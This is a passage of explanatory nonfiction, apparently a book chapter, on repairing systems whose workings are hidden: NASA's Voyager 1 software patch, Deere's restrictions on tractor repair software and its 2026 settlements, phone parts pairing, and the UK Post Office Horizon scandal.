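The engineers could not replace the chip, so they decided to store the lost code elsewhere in the memory. They had to split it into pieces because no single free space could hold all of it. A made-up example, a memory of thirteen cells, shows why this is harder than copying the code. The computer runs the instructions in order, starting at cell 0, unless one of them sends it to another cell. A dead chip has spoiled cells 3 to 6.

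| Cell | Before the failure | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Go to 3 | **Go to 7** |
| 1 | Send the package | Send the package |
| 2 | Go to 0 | Go to 0 |
| 3 | Read the temperature | (dead) |
| 4 | Read the voltage | (dead) |
| 5 | Package both readings | (dead) |
| 6 | Go to 1 | (dead) |
| 7 | (free) | Read the temperature |
| 8 | (free) | Read the voltage |
| 9 | (free) | **Go to 11** |
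| 10 | Time on the clock | Time on the clock |
| 11 | (free) | Package both readings |
| 12 | (free) | Go to 1 |

The lost routine had four instructions, but the two free spaces have room for only three and two, so the routine has to be split. A new instruction in cell 9 makes the computer skip the clock reading and continue at cell 11, which brings the repaired routine to five cells. Cell 0 was undamaged, but it also has to change because it still sends the computer to cell 3.

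In a real memory, references like the one in cell 0 can be anywhere, and missing one would send the computer back into the dead cells. Automatically changing every 3 to a 7 would not be safe, because the same row of ones and zeros can be an address in one place and a temperature in another, and the change would corrupt the temperature. Whoever moves the code therefore has to know what each number is for.

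The JPL engineers did this work by hand. Mellstrom told EEJournal that the computer's assembly language, the written form of its instructions, was documented, but the development tools, test hardware and software emulators no longer existed. To save time, the team chose not to build a simulation of the processor, so nobody could run the new code before sending it. Mellstrom said "verification of the code was by inspection only".

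On 18 April, the team sent the first piece of code, which packages data about the probe's own condition. The reply on 20 April showed that the change had worked, and the engineers could check the probe's health for the first time in five months, NASA announced. Starting with this code made sense because its data would help the engineers judge the rest. Sending it also tested the patch, which had not been tested on Earth.

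Commands sent on 17 May restarted the flow of science data. Two of the four working instruments returned usable measurements at once, and the other two needed more work. On 13 June NASA announced that all four were returning usable data again. Popular Science's *Voyager 1 defies the odds yet again and is back online* lists the remaining work, including resynchronising the timekeeping software across the three onboard computers and doing maintenance on a tape recorder.

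### Recovering lost knowledge

In Readly's *Space agency provides exceedingly long-distance tech support* (2023), Waggoner discussed an earlier Voyager software patch, which changed how often the thrusters fired. He said that people at JPL had made up the machine language themselves, and that the software was not necessarily well written because the people writing it were still learning. Engineers change it by writing over individual bits, which he compared to the poke command that Apple II owners typed to put a number into a memory cell. The "poke" of March 2024 instead prompted the computer to try another part of its program.

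In Mellstrom's account, the engineers had documentation for the language, but they lacked the tools that would normally catch a mistake and many of the people who could have explained the design. Popular accounts often make the language sound like the main obstacle instead. The full title of Space Daily's *NASA still maintains some of the Voyager spacecraft code* says that almost nobody on Earth fully understands it any more.

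Much of the knowledge the engineers did have was on paper. In FOX6's *NASA engineers have renewed hope to fix hobbled Voyager 1*, Spilker said that circuit diagrams of the FDS, covered with sticky notes, hung in a room at JPL while engineers searched old notes and contacted retired colleagues. Dodd compared the search to an archaeological dig. According to Space Daily, the mission lost more of its paperwork each time the project moved offices, although Dodd considered what remained reasonably good.

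Some of the documentation was less good than the team would have liked. While researching an article on Voyager's computers, a writer for Hackaday kept finding references to a paper on the design of the FDS processor. JPL had no copy, and the Voyager engineers had never heard of the paper but were keen to see it. The writer could find only one copy, among a former professor's papers at Wichita State University in Kansas, in a library closed off by building work. A reader then found from the catalogue that the same box held memos on reprogramming the FDS in flight and on simulating all three of the probe's computers. The repair succeeded without the paper, so it was evidently not essential, but the engineers could not have known that beforehand because they did not know the paper existed.

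Retired staff helped to fill the gaps. Bob Rasmussen had joined Voyager's systems engineering team in 1975 and had been retired for just over a year when JPL asked him for help with an earlier bout of garbled data in 2022. That problem took a few months, and he stayed on call afterwards, so he was available in November 2023. Waggoner said a retired software engineer had also come back to work on the thruster patch and put in a lot of overtime. With their help, the team did not have to rely on documents alone, although many of the people who built the spacecraft are, as Dodd has said, no longer alive.

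The engineers studied how earlier teams had dealt with faults, and Dodd told Scientific American that they could often see what those teams had done but not why. They could diagnose and repair the computer without being able to fully explain its design. That was enough to move a block of code, because they could see what each instruction did and what referred to it. Removing an odd-looking precaution would be riskier, since they might discover its purpose only after it was gone.

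### Why this computer could be read

The repair succeeded because the FDS memory is tiny, as well as because the engineers were diligent. At one minute per word, a person could read all 8,192 words in about 137 hours, or three and a half working weeks. Reading the parameters of a small language model, with a billion of them, would take about 1,900 years at the same rate without stopping. People also wrote the FDS program and included each instruction for a reason, so a reader could sensibly ask what it was for. Training sets a model's parameters without anyone choosing a purpose for each one. The repair is good evidence that people can recover lost understanding of a small machine that other people designed, but it gives little evidence about whether they could understand a large one that nobody designed in detail.

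The FDS was also built so that its memory could be rewritten by radio, and the archived memos on reprogramming it in flight suggest that its designers took this seriously from early on. According to a comment on the Hackaday article, part of the FDS memory on the twin probe, Voyager 2, failed less than a week before the probe reached Uranus in 1986, and engineers installed a fix four days before the closest approach. A separate computer receives commands from Earth and passes them on, so the team could still reach Voyager 1's FDS after it had stopped producing readable data, and could probably have sent a second patch if the first had been wrong. If the program had been fixed permanently in the chips, the same diagnosis would have been of no use.

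The people who understood the computer also had access to it and the authority to change it. An outsider with the same skills could not have made the repair. Another commenter on the Hackaday article says that the FDS software is available only inside JPL, and only NASA had the antennas and the permission to send the patch. This combination of expertise, access and authority is unusual and costs money to maintain. Foust (2026), in *Light-day journey*, puts the cost of running the Voyagers at about $5–7 million a year and reports that NASA has been reconsidering how readily it extends old missions. A mission that lost its funding would lose the antenna time at once and the expertise more gradually, as people retired or moved to other projects.

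### The failure of November 2026

On 14 November 2026, exactly three years after the first failure, an antenna in Canberra picked up Voyager 1's carrier signal with no science or engineering data on it. Four days later the probe became the first human-made object to reach one light-day from Earth, about 25.9 billion kilometres, so a command and its reply now take two days together.

The diagnosis began the same way as before. The carrier shows that the transmitter works and that the orientation computer is keeping the antenna pointed at Earth, according to IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone*. NASA suspects the computer that gathers and formats the data, which is the job of the FDS, but has not confirmed this. It is also looking for a link with a 48-hour loss of communications in October. *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* (Tangermann,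 2026) reports that the probe resumed sending data by itself that time.

NASA has said that the earlier repair is guiding the team's approach to this failure. In 2023 the engineers needed weeks to settle on the FDS. This time they suspected the same kind of computer within days, though it may not turn out to be the cause. They also know that a poke can produce a readout after normal data have stopped, and what that readout looks like. They presumably have a recent copy of the memory to compare it with, and a record of where they put the code they moved. Dodd said at a press event on 19 November that the problem was "not something unseen before" and that she was confident the data would return.

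Experience with similar faults can also mislead engineers. In early 2024 the team suspected a flipped bit, partly because it had dealt with flipped bits before, but the cause was a dead chip. The symptoms may also differ this time, since the 2023 signal carried a repeating pattern and Foust says the new one carries no data. If another memory chip has failed, the engineers may be able to move the code again, but they will probably have less free memory for it. A fault in the processor, or in the unit that puts data on the carrier signal, would need a different repair, if one is possible.

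NASA expects the diagnosis to take weeks or longer. In its latest statement, on 27 November, it said only that the team was still looking for the cause.

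## Deere tractors and smartphones: repair blocked by software

The engineers who repaired Voyager 1 could send it any program they wrote, because NASA owns the probe and controls the radio link. Owners of newer tractors and phones do not have the same freedom. A farmer may identify a failed part and fit the right replacement correctly, and still have a tractor that does not work, because the new part needs software that the maker gives only to its dealers.

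Deere & Company, which sells its machines under the name John Deere, is the largest maker of farm equipment in the United States. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal competition law, sued the company over its repair software, and five states later joined the case. Much of what outsiders know about Deere's restrictions comes from the FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2025), which quotes internal company documents. The complaint presents one side's allegations, which have not been tested at trial because the parties agreed in July 2026 to settle.

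### A new part that does nothing

Deere began putting electronic control units into its large tractors and combine harvesters in the late 1980s. Each unit is a small computer that monitors and controls particular functions, and a large machine can now have more than 20 of them. When a unit detects something abnormal, it records a diagnostic trouble code, which the driver can see on a display. The code narrows the search but doesn't identify the broken part. A code for low oil pressure, for example, could mean that the pressure is low, the sensor has failed or a wire has come loose.

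Suppose a tractor's rear hitch, the arm that lifts a plough, stops moving because its control unit has failed. The display shows a code for lost contact with the unit. The farmer checks the fuse, measures the voltage at the unit's plug and tests the signal wires. All are fine, so the fault is almost certainly in the unit. This is a better diagnosis than Benzon's. Fitting the replacement involves only a few bolts and a plug.

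The hitch still doesn't move, because the new unit lacks the software made for this particular tractor, which comes in what Deere calls a payload file. A dealer's technician connects a laptop to the tractor, downloads the file from Deere's server and installs it. The technician then calibrates the unit, so that the right sensor reading counts as "fully raised", clears the old code and runs a test. None of these steps requires the technician to understand the software any better than the farmer does. The trade calls the installation "reprogramming", although the technician doesn't change the program. According to the complaint, the dealer's tool does not let technicians modify the file or see its source code, the form programmers read and write.

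Dealers generally charged $130 to $200 an hour in 2024, and usually charged for travel time too. At $200 an hour, a technician who drives an hour each way and spends half an hour on the tractor costs the farmer $500, plus the price of the part. During harvest, the delay may cost the farmer more than the bill does. Such visits are common because some sensors and valves, like control units, need to be reprogrammed by a technician. Technicians reprogrammed Deere farm equipment 1.8 million times worldwide in the year to June 2023.

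Farmers also had trouble telling in advance which faults would need a dealer. Across 14 families of equipment, the FTC counted 2,958 fault codes that only a dealer could resolve, and just 185 came with a message telling the owner to contact one. Deere had no list of these codes, and a company witness said that compiling one would take sixteen hours of engineers' time for each model, among other work. The FTC argues that this uncertainty drove owners to dealers even for repairs they could have done themselves.

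### Two versions of Service ADVISOR

Deere developed the dealers' program, Service ADVISOR, around 1999. In 2017 the company began offering a reduced version, Customer Service ADVISOR, to farmers and independent repairers. In its reply to the lawsuit, John Deere (2025) described the customer version's functions much as the FTC did.

| Task | Customer version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Read fault codes | Yes, with less diagnostic information | Yes |
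| Clear fault codes | Yes | Yes |
| Calibrate control units | Some | Yes |
| Install software on control units | No | Yes |
| Search Deere's database of known solutions | No | Yes |
| Put a new problem to Deere's engineers | No | Yes |

The customer version helps with only the first half of the hitch repair. It cost $3,160 for the first year and $2,560 for each renewal. One Deere employee wrote that nearly all customers would find the price prohibitive, "but then we can't be accused of not making it available". Other companies, including Bosch, sell repair tools that partly work with Deere machines, but none can read every code or install the payload files.

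Deere called the lawsuit baseless and said it was a leader in self-repair, pointing to the customer version and a free app that looks up trouble codes. According to CBS News' *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment*, it also argued that it could not monopolise repair services because it does not directly provide them. Dealers carry out the repairs, and many are independent businesses. But Deere makes much of its money from parts, and dealers use Deere's own parts almost exclusively, while farmers and independent repairers more often buy cheaper ones. The complaint quotes an executive saying that "if we get the machine in the shop we can control the parts". The remark is good evidence that Deere had a commercial motive for restricting repair, though it could also have had a legitimate reason.

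### The settlements of 2026

By the time Deere settled, it had launched Operations Center PRO Service, a tool that lets owners install software on replacement parts. Two agreements now cover what Deere must provide and to whom.

The first, announced in April 2026, settles a lawsuit by farmers and includes a $99 million fund for those who paid dealers for repairs between January 2018 and May 2026. DTN's *Deere Settles Repair Lawsuit for $99M* (2026) puts their number at well over 200,000. If all claimed, the average payment would be less than $500 before lawyers' fees, about the price of the one visit for the hitch. The farmers' lawyers defended the deal by citing the risk of losing. The appeals court has not settled how to define a market for repairs to a single brand, so the case could have gone on for years and won the farmers nothing.

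Each farmer's share depends on the hours of labour that dealers spent on their machines. The farmers' lawyers obtained the hours for each machine from Deere, as the University of Maryland's *In re* guide to the case explains, and claim forms may arrive with the figures filled in. This weakens an objection from Willie Cade of the Repair Association, which campaigns for repair rights, that most farmers know only what they paid. Koons (2026), in *Farmers have until Dec. 31 to file claims in Deere settlement*, reports that Cade also complained that farmers must decide without knowing how many others will share the fund. Judge Iain Johnston has given the settlement preliminary approval. Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026) gives 19 January 2027 as the date of the hearing on whether the deal is fair. Jared Wilson, a Missouri farmer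 and former lead plaintiff, objects that the compensation is inadequate.

The FTC and the five states reached their own settlement with Deere on 8 July. It pays the states $1 million for their costs and pays farmers nothing. Deere and the farmers' lawyers have agreed that the two settlements cover the same repair resources, but the FTC settlement also requires Deere to report regularly to the government and open its records for inspection.

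An appendix to the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) lists 27 functions that Deere must offer owners and independent repairers for ten years. They include reading and clearing codes, installing software on control units, calibrating and testing, resetting electronic locks for a repair, and restarting a machine after an emissions fault shuts it down. Owners also get manuals, circuit diagrams and Deere's published solutions to known problems. When Deere gives a new repair tool to more than half of its US dealer locations, it must offer that tool to everyone else. Dealers may not retaliate against customers who do their own repairs.

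Deere can charge for all this on "fair and reasonable terms". The order lists seven factors for judging a price, including what dealers pay, what other manufacturers charge and what owners can afford. Ferguson (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, explains that the FTC included affordability to stop Deere from offering the tools at prices owners can't afford. This is a sensible response to the employee's remark about the customer version. But the order does not set a maximum price or a weight for each factor, so the FTC may have to argue about particular prices in court.

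The order makes an exception for a limited number of Deere models with engines from an unnamed supplier. Deere needs the supplier's approval before sharing certain functions for those engines, including replacing and reprogramming their control units. Deere must make its "reasonable best efforts" to get that approval, but the order sets no deadline for the supplier to give it. Deere also does not have to share dealers' business systems, such as software for sales, record-keeping and estimating costs, and it can ask for more time to meet any deadline if it shows good cause. The order covers only farm equipment. A separate lawsuit over Deere's construction and forestry machines continues, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Deere Agrees to Settle FTC Lawsuit*.

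Dealers can submit faults that nobody has seen before to a helpdesk, where Deere's engineers try to solve them. The appendix gives owners the published solutions and a contact centre that can direct them to the right manual, but it does not list the helpdesk. Owners could argue that the helpdesk falls under a general clause covering anything "reasonably necessary" for repair. If that argument fails, dealers will still have an advantage with the hardest faults.

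The order takes legal effect only when Judge Johnston signs it. Until then, its ten-year term does not begin and Deere cannot be held in contempt for violating it. The FTC still listed the case as pending in late July, and the National Agricultural Law Center also says the court has not yet approved the order. Deere has promised to comply in the meantime, and most of the functions should already be available. It has until 31 December 2026 to provide several others, including repairs without an internet connection, which farmers need in fields with no signal.

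Lipton (2026), in *Deere Settlement Is a Win for the Right to Repair*, reports that advocates welcomed the settlement but asked why the government had not gone to trial. A trial would have tested the internal documents in public, but farmers would have waited longer for the tools. In October the FTC and the Department of Agriculture opened a wider inquiry into barriers to buying and repairing farm equipment. Asianet Newsable's *DE, CNH, CAT, AGCO Stocks Slump* says the agencies are accepting comments until 7 December.

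### Phones that recognise their own parts

Phone makers use a similar restriction called parts pairing. A screen, battery or camera can carry a chip with a serial number, which the factory also stores in the phone. When the phone starts, its software compares each part's number with the stored one. If they differ, the software can switch off the part, disable some of its features or show a warning. To make a replacement work fully, someone has to record its number in the phone using the maker's software.

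A repairer can see the effect by swapping the genuine, working screens of two identical new iPhones. On many models, each phone has treated its new screen as unknown and turned off True Tone, which adapts the display's colours to the light in the room. After a battery swap, an iPhone may stop showing how worn the battery is. In 2021 repairers found that replacing an iPhone 13's screen disabled Face ID, which unlocks the phone by recognising its owner's face, unless they moved a tiny chip from the old screen to the new one under a microscope. Apple soon removed that restriction with a software update, so the new screens could already work with Face ID.

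Pairing also undermines the swapping method that Levin and Miyake taught to novices. A paired part that doesn't work after a swap may be broken, or it may be in the wrong phone. The same is true of a control unit that a farmer borrows from a neighbour's tractor. So besides frustrating people who understand a machine from the inside, pairing takes away one of the best methods for people who don't.

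A law Oregon passed in 2024 bars makers of consumer electronics from using parts pairing to stop a working replacement part from functioning, reduce a device's performance or show misleading warnings that the owner cannot immediately dismiss. The law took effect on 1 January 2025, but its ban on pairing covers only models that first went on sale after that date, so millions of older phones are excluded. The state's attorney general cannot seek penalties, of up to $1,000 a day, until July 2027. Google supported the bill, while Apple opposed the ban on pairing.

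The European Union's repair directive, adopted in 2024, required member states to apply its rules from 31 July 2026. Makers of phones, tablets, washing machines and several other products must repair them for a reasonable price even after the legal guarantee has expired. The directive does not cover tractors. Makers may not use contracts, hardware or software to obstruct repair unless they have "legitimate and objective" reasons, such as protecting intellectual property. They will probably rely on that exception to defend pairing, and courts have yet to settle how far it extends. Because a directive works through national laws, a phone owner in a country that has not yet passed such a law cannot normally enforce the directive against the manufacturer.

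### The makers' reasons

The best reason for pairing phone parts is to deter theft. A thief who cannot unlock a stolen phone can still sell its screen and cameras, and pairing makes them worth less. But the software could block only parts from phones that their owners have locked or reported stolen. Apple moved in this direction in 2024, when it began letting owners of newer iPhones pair used Apple parts on the phone itself, while restricting parts from locked phones.

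The security argument is strong for a few parts, such as the fingerprint sensor. A criminal might unlock a phone by replacing its sensor with a device that sends a recorded fingerprint. Apple's sensors share a secret key with the phone's security processor to prevent this. Replacing a battery can't unlock a phone, though, and a warning about an unfamiliar battery would address most of the safety concern without disabling anything.

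Much of the dispute over tractors has concerned emissions. Some owners want to disable the equipment that cleans the exhaust, which is illegal, and Deere has argued that wider access would make this easier. Its staff seem to have had other reasons for making the argument. A dealer quoted in the complaint called environmental compliance "the magic bullet to kill Right to Repair Legislation", and Deere's employees acknowledged government guidance that independent shops should have the same emissions repair tools as dealers. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Deere of evading its duties under the Clean Air Act by withholding those tools.

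This argument has a technical weakness, whatever the motives behind it. The full tool installs Deere's own file and doesn't let the user alter it, so it gives farmers no new way to change how the engine runs. RFD-TV's *Deere Settlement Gives Farmers Repair Claim Deadline Window* reports that the class settlement also limits changes to core software and factory performance settings. The function that restarts a machine after an emissions shutdown is still a real risk, because someone could use it without fixing the fault. A dishonest dealer could do that too, but supervising hundreds of thousands of farmers will be harder than supervising dealers, who have contracts with Deere and had 1,557 locations in the United States and Canada in 2023.

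In its statement on the FTC settlement, which AgriNews (2026) carried, Deere still speaks of preserving "equipment safety and innovation". A badly calibrated hitch could injure someone, but a mistake in replacing a blade or hydraulic hose can be just as dangerous, and farmers have always done those repairs without the maker's permission. Giving farmers the calibration and testing software should make repairs safer than leaving them to guess.

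Trade secrets are a good reason to keep source code private, but they don't justify withholding a file that every dealer can install. The FTC order lets Deere keep its intellectual property and requires it only to license the tools. According to the complaint, car and diesel truck makers in the United States already enable independent repair, and Deere does so in other parts of the world. None of the makers' reasons justifies a rule that only dealers may finish a repair, although several justify checking who is doing the work and whether a file is genuine.

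The cost of the restrictions is harder to estimate. Deere's own analysis found that independent repairers charged as much as dealers, or more, in only two states. This is good evidence of a difference in price, because the company had no reason to exaggerate it. Warren put the total cost to American farmers at $4.2 billion a year. According to the website for the farmers' settlement, the access the settlement provides is worth between $294 million and $648 million. Even if the higher figure covered only one year, it would be less than a sixth of Warren's. The two estimates may not measure the same losses, but they are so far apart that neither is a reliable guide to the total. The harm from delay is especially uncertain, since losing the use of a tractor for three days does little harm in January but may mean losing part of a crop in October.

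### What access gives an owner

Access to the software solves the whole problem for the farmer with the new hitch unit, because the diagnosis was right, the part was in place, and the only step left was to install a file. Access also helps farmers who will never touch the software, because they can hire an independent mechanic who may be nearer or cheaper than the dealer. Many of these mechanics used to work for Deere dealers, so they have the skill and have lacked only the software. If each district has a few such mechanics, most farmers can rely on them.

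A right of access addresses only one of Burrell's three sources of opacity, secrecy. It would not have helped the repair shop that could not recover a customer's files, because the staff there lacked training. It also does not make a tractor with 20 control units any simpler. A fault in one unit can still produce a code in another, and even a mechanic with every manual has to work out how the units affect each other.

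Deere also still keeps its code secret, so neither farmers nor dealers' technicians can read or change it. Suppose the hitch fails because a mistake in Deere's program makes it misread the sensor in cold weather. The farmer can now reinstall the file, but this will not fix the problem because the file contains the mistake. Under the order, the farmer can report a suspected design defect to Deere's contact centre, but then has to wait for a Deere engineer to correct it.

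## The Post Office Horizon scandal: people judged by a system they could not inspect

Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most of Britain's post office branches, often could not see when the Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, had gone wrong, unlike a farmer whose tractor hitch won't move. Horizon showed only that a branch held less money than it should, as it would after a theft. From 1999, the Post Office, a state-owned company that could bring its own prosecutions, used Horizon's figures to demand money from subpostmasters and take many of them to court.

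### From a delivery of cash to a false shortfall

Horizon, which the technology company Fujitsu supplied and ran, kept an account for each branch. When a clerk sold £10 of stamps and entered the sale, Horizon took £10 off the branch's stock and added £10 to its cash. At the end of each accounting period, the subpostmaster counted the cash and stock and typed in the totals. The shortfall was Horizon's total minus the subpostmaster's. A clerk's theft, a mistake with change and a wrong entry in Horizon could all produce the same shortfall.

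*Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (Fraser, 2019), an appendix to the High Court judgment on Horizon, lists the faults the court considered. One of them, the Dalmellington bug, named after a Scottish branch, affected cash that a main branch sent to a smaller one, such as a counter in a village hall. The subpostmaster scanned the barcode on the pouch, and Horizon added the value to the branch's cash. Sometimes the screen then failed to clear, and every further press of Enter recorded the same pouch again. The invented amounts below show how the bug worked.

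| Event | Cash in the branch | Cash according to Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Before the delivery | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| £5,000 pouch arrives, first press of Enter | £7,000 | £7,000 |
| Second press | £7,000 | £12,000 |
| Third press | £7,000 | £17,000 |

When the subpostmaster counts the cash, Horizon shows a shortfall of £10,000. Each press after the first adds the value of the pouch to the false shortfall. Nobody has taken anything, so searching the branch for the money is useless.

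A careful subpostmaster had some chance of diagnosing this fault, because the same pouch appeared three times in the records and the shortfall was an exact multiple of its value. The first fault on Fraser's list, the Receipts and Payments Mismatch, was much harder to spot from a branch. It could remove a discrepancy from the branch's accounts but leave it in the Post Office's central ones, so the subpostmaster saw balanced accounts.

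The subpostmasters' older standard contract made them liable only for losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error, and for any losses their assistants caused. In practice, the Post Office expected them to pay for any shortfall unless they could show that it was not their fault. From 2005, a subpostmaster had to either make up the difference or accept it as a debt before moving on to the next accounting period, and the screen had no option for disputing it. Some people who couldn't pay recorded cash they did not have so that they could open the next morning. That exposed them to a charge of false accounting even if the original shortfall had never existed.

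### Who could see the records

| | Subpostmaster | Post Office | Fujitsu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch's recent transactions | On screen and in printouts | In its central accounts | Yes |
| Full audit record of the branch's entries | No | On request to Fujitsu | Yes |
| Log of known faults | No | Only what Fujitsu passed on | Yes |
| Changing a branch's records remotely | No | Only through Fujitsu | Yes |

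The printouts were of limited use to a subpostmaster who suspected Horizon was at fault, because Horizon produced them. An independent expert could learn more from the audit record, a detailed history of what the terminals had sent, but the Post Office often prosecuted without asking Fujitsu for it. Fujitsu's Known Error Log described faults its support staff had met and how to recognise and handle them. Yet many subpostmasters who rang the helpline came away believing that nobody else had their problem.

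Fujitsu's staff could also add or change transactions in a branch's accounts, sometimes without the subpostmaster knowing. The Post Office denied this for years. The denial mattered because the case against a subpostmaster usually depended on the inference that, since only people in the branch could have made these entries, one of them must be responsible for the loss.

### The presumption that the computer was right

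Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer record in an English criminal court to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, thought this requirement was burdensome and did little to catch errors. The Post Office agreed in a 1995 letter to the Commission, which Computer Weekly revealed. Parliament repealed the section, and the courts returned to the common-law presumption, described in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

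A defendant may rebut the presumption, but Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that the necessary evidence is unlikely to be available without access to the system. To persuade a judge to order the release of particular records, defendants had to explain why those records might matter, which was difficult without having seen them.

Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, got further than most in challenging Horizon. At her trial in 2010 for stealing about £74,000, she had a computing expert, and her lawyers had asked repeatedly for Horizon's records but received only some of them. Staff at Fujitsu and the Post Office already knew about the Receipts and Payments Mismatch bug and had discussed how it might affect court cases, but the defence did not know about it. Knowing about it would have given the jury a reason to doubt assurances about the system, although the bug was in a newer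 version of Horizon than the one behind Misra's shortfall and could not have explained the missing money. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

The presumption's role in the convictions can be overstated. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* notes that, as far as its author knows, nobody quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case. Many defendants pleaded guilty to false accounting so that the Post Office would drop a charge of theft, and no court then examined Horizon. The old law, section 69, might not have saved the others either, because Fujitsu employees gave assurances in some prosecutions, in much the same words as that section, that the system had been working properly. The presumption probably did its damage earlier, by letting the Post Office prepare a case without first asking whether the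 figures were right.

The presumption did not remove prosecutors' duty to disclose material that might undermine their case. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and held that the Post Office's failures of investigation and disclosure had made the prosecutions an abuse of process.

### Comparing notes

Subpostmasters built their case against Horizon by finding one another, not by reading its code. Alan Bates, who had lost his branch in Wales after refusing to accept its shortfalls, founded the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance in 2009, the year Computer Weekly published the stories of seven people with similar losses. One unexplained shortfall looks like carelessness or theft, but similar reports from people who had never met pointed to the system they all used.

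The Post Office could have made this comparison much earlier. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, counts 90 convictions in the 11 years before 1999 and more than 900 from then until 2015, a rise from about 8 a year to more than 50. Managers might have replied that a better accounting system was catching thieves whom paper records had missed. They could have tested that by looking for the money, since someone who steals tens of thousands of pounds usually spends it or puts it somewhere.

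Bates and 554 others sued. Their expert, Jason Coyne, worked through the error log and thousands of Fujitsu's fault reports, which the Post Office had resisted handing over. The Post Office's expert, Robert Worden, relied partly on a statistical argument that bugs were very unlikely to have caused the claimants' losses. The judge, Mr Justice Fraser, rejected Worden's calculation because of its assumptions.

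A system's average reliability can mislead even when the figure is correct. Suppose Horizon produced a false shortfall in only one monthly account in 10,000. Across 12,000 branches, 15 years of monthly accounts would total 2.16 million and include 216 false shortfalls. If real thefts were equally rare, about half the people investigated because of large shortfalls would be innocent. Horizon's reliability across all branches is therefore weak evidence about the few that end up in court, because those branches were selected for their shortfalls.

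In March 2019 Fraser ruled on the contract, largely in the subpostmasters' favour. In December he ruled on the software, finding that bugs had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts, that the original Horizon was not remotely robust, and that Fujitsu could alter branch records remotely (High Court, 2019). The version introduced in 2010 was better but still had many faults. In *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*, Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020) conclude that a party needs a realistic case and carefully prepared evidence. Green had led the claimants' legal team, but the judge was at least as critical of the Post Office as the paper is, comparing its denials to maintaining that the earth is flat.

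The Post Office had settled with the claimants for £58 million days before the second ruling. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system* reports that most of the money went on legal fees. Without those fees, the settlement would have come to about £104,000 for each claimant, and some of them had lost homes and businesses.

### Convictions, redress and blame

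Counts of the convictions vary. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* gives more than 700 between 2000 and 2015, close to the number the Post Office brought itself. Higher totals include cases brought by other prosecutors. The public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, puts the number of people prosecuted and convicted across the UK at about 1,000. City AM reports that 50 to 60 defendants were not convicted and about 236 people went to prison.

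The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland on 24 May 2024, and Scotland passed a similar law. Parliament did this without examining each case, accepting that a few guilty people might be cleared because the alternative was to make hundreds of innocent people wait for an appeal. Some still had to wait. Lord Beamish, a long-standing campaigner, told the House of Lords in February 2026 that a woman in Northumberland, prosecuted in 1998, had received the letter overturning her conviction only the previous Saturday, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* (2026).

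The inquiry published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. *Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025) reports that Williams found senior and junior Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the original Horizon could make errors. The company nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Williams also found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* puts the number of people eligible for redress at around 10,000, and the government had paid out more than £1 billion by June 2025.

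That volume dealt with the harm to victims and their compensation, and left blame for later. The police are also slow. By the spring of 2026 they had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports their warning that files due to reach prosecutors in early 2028 could be up to five years late unless the team of 111 nearly doubled.

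### Attempts to change the presumption

Nine experts warned the government about the presumption in 2020, the Law Gazette reports. The Ministry of Justice took evidence from January to April 2025. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed bringing back section 69. Her more practical revised version, in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), would let a court admit computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. Otherwise, the court would need to be reasonably satisfied that the evidence was reliable.

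The objection to reform is that computers now produce so much evidence, from phone records to breath tests, that proving all of it reliable would bring the courts to a halt. This is a good argument against section 69 but a weak one against Chakrabarti's revision, which requires proof only when there is a real dispute. Other countries also seem able to require proof of reliability. Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters since he was an MP, read out the minister's own comparisons: France requires digital evidence to be shown reliable and unaltered, and Germany requires systems to pass formal tests.

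Baroness Kidron raised the harder problem when she asked how someone harmed by a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system, as Parallel Parliament records. The problem could remain under Chakrabarti's wording, because a defendant with no records might fail to persuade a judge that a challenge was reasonable.

Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment in March after the minister, Baroness Levitt, promised to pursue the matter through court rules. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, approved a draft on 1 May for ministers to discuss with the peers, according to its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026). The committee also discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof, in every case, that a computer had worked.

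The draft is much less ambitious than the amendment. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes it as encouraging compliance with conditions that are already law. One of these, in section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, requires proof that the information a person supplied to a machine was accurate. That would not obviously catch the Dalmellington bug, where the pouch held the amount on its label but the program counted it too many times. The next set of rules, the Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), did not change the part on hearsay evidence, where the draft would have gone. When most of those rules took effect on 5 October, the presumption was still in force.

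### The power to dispute a machine's account

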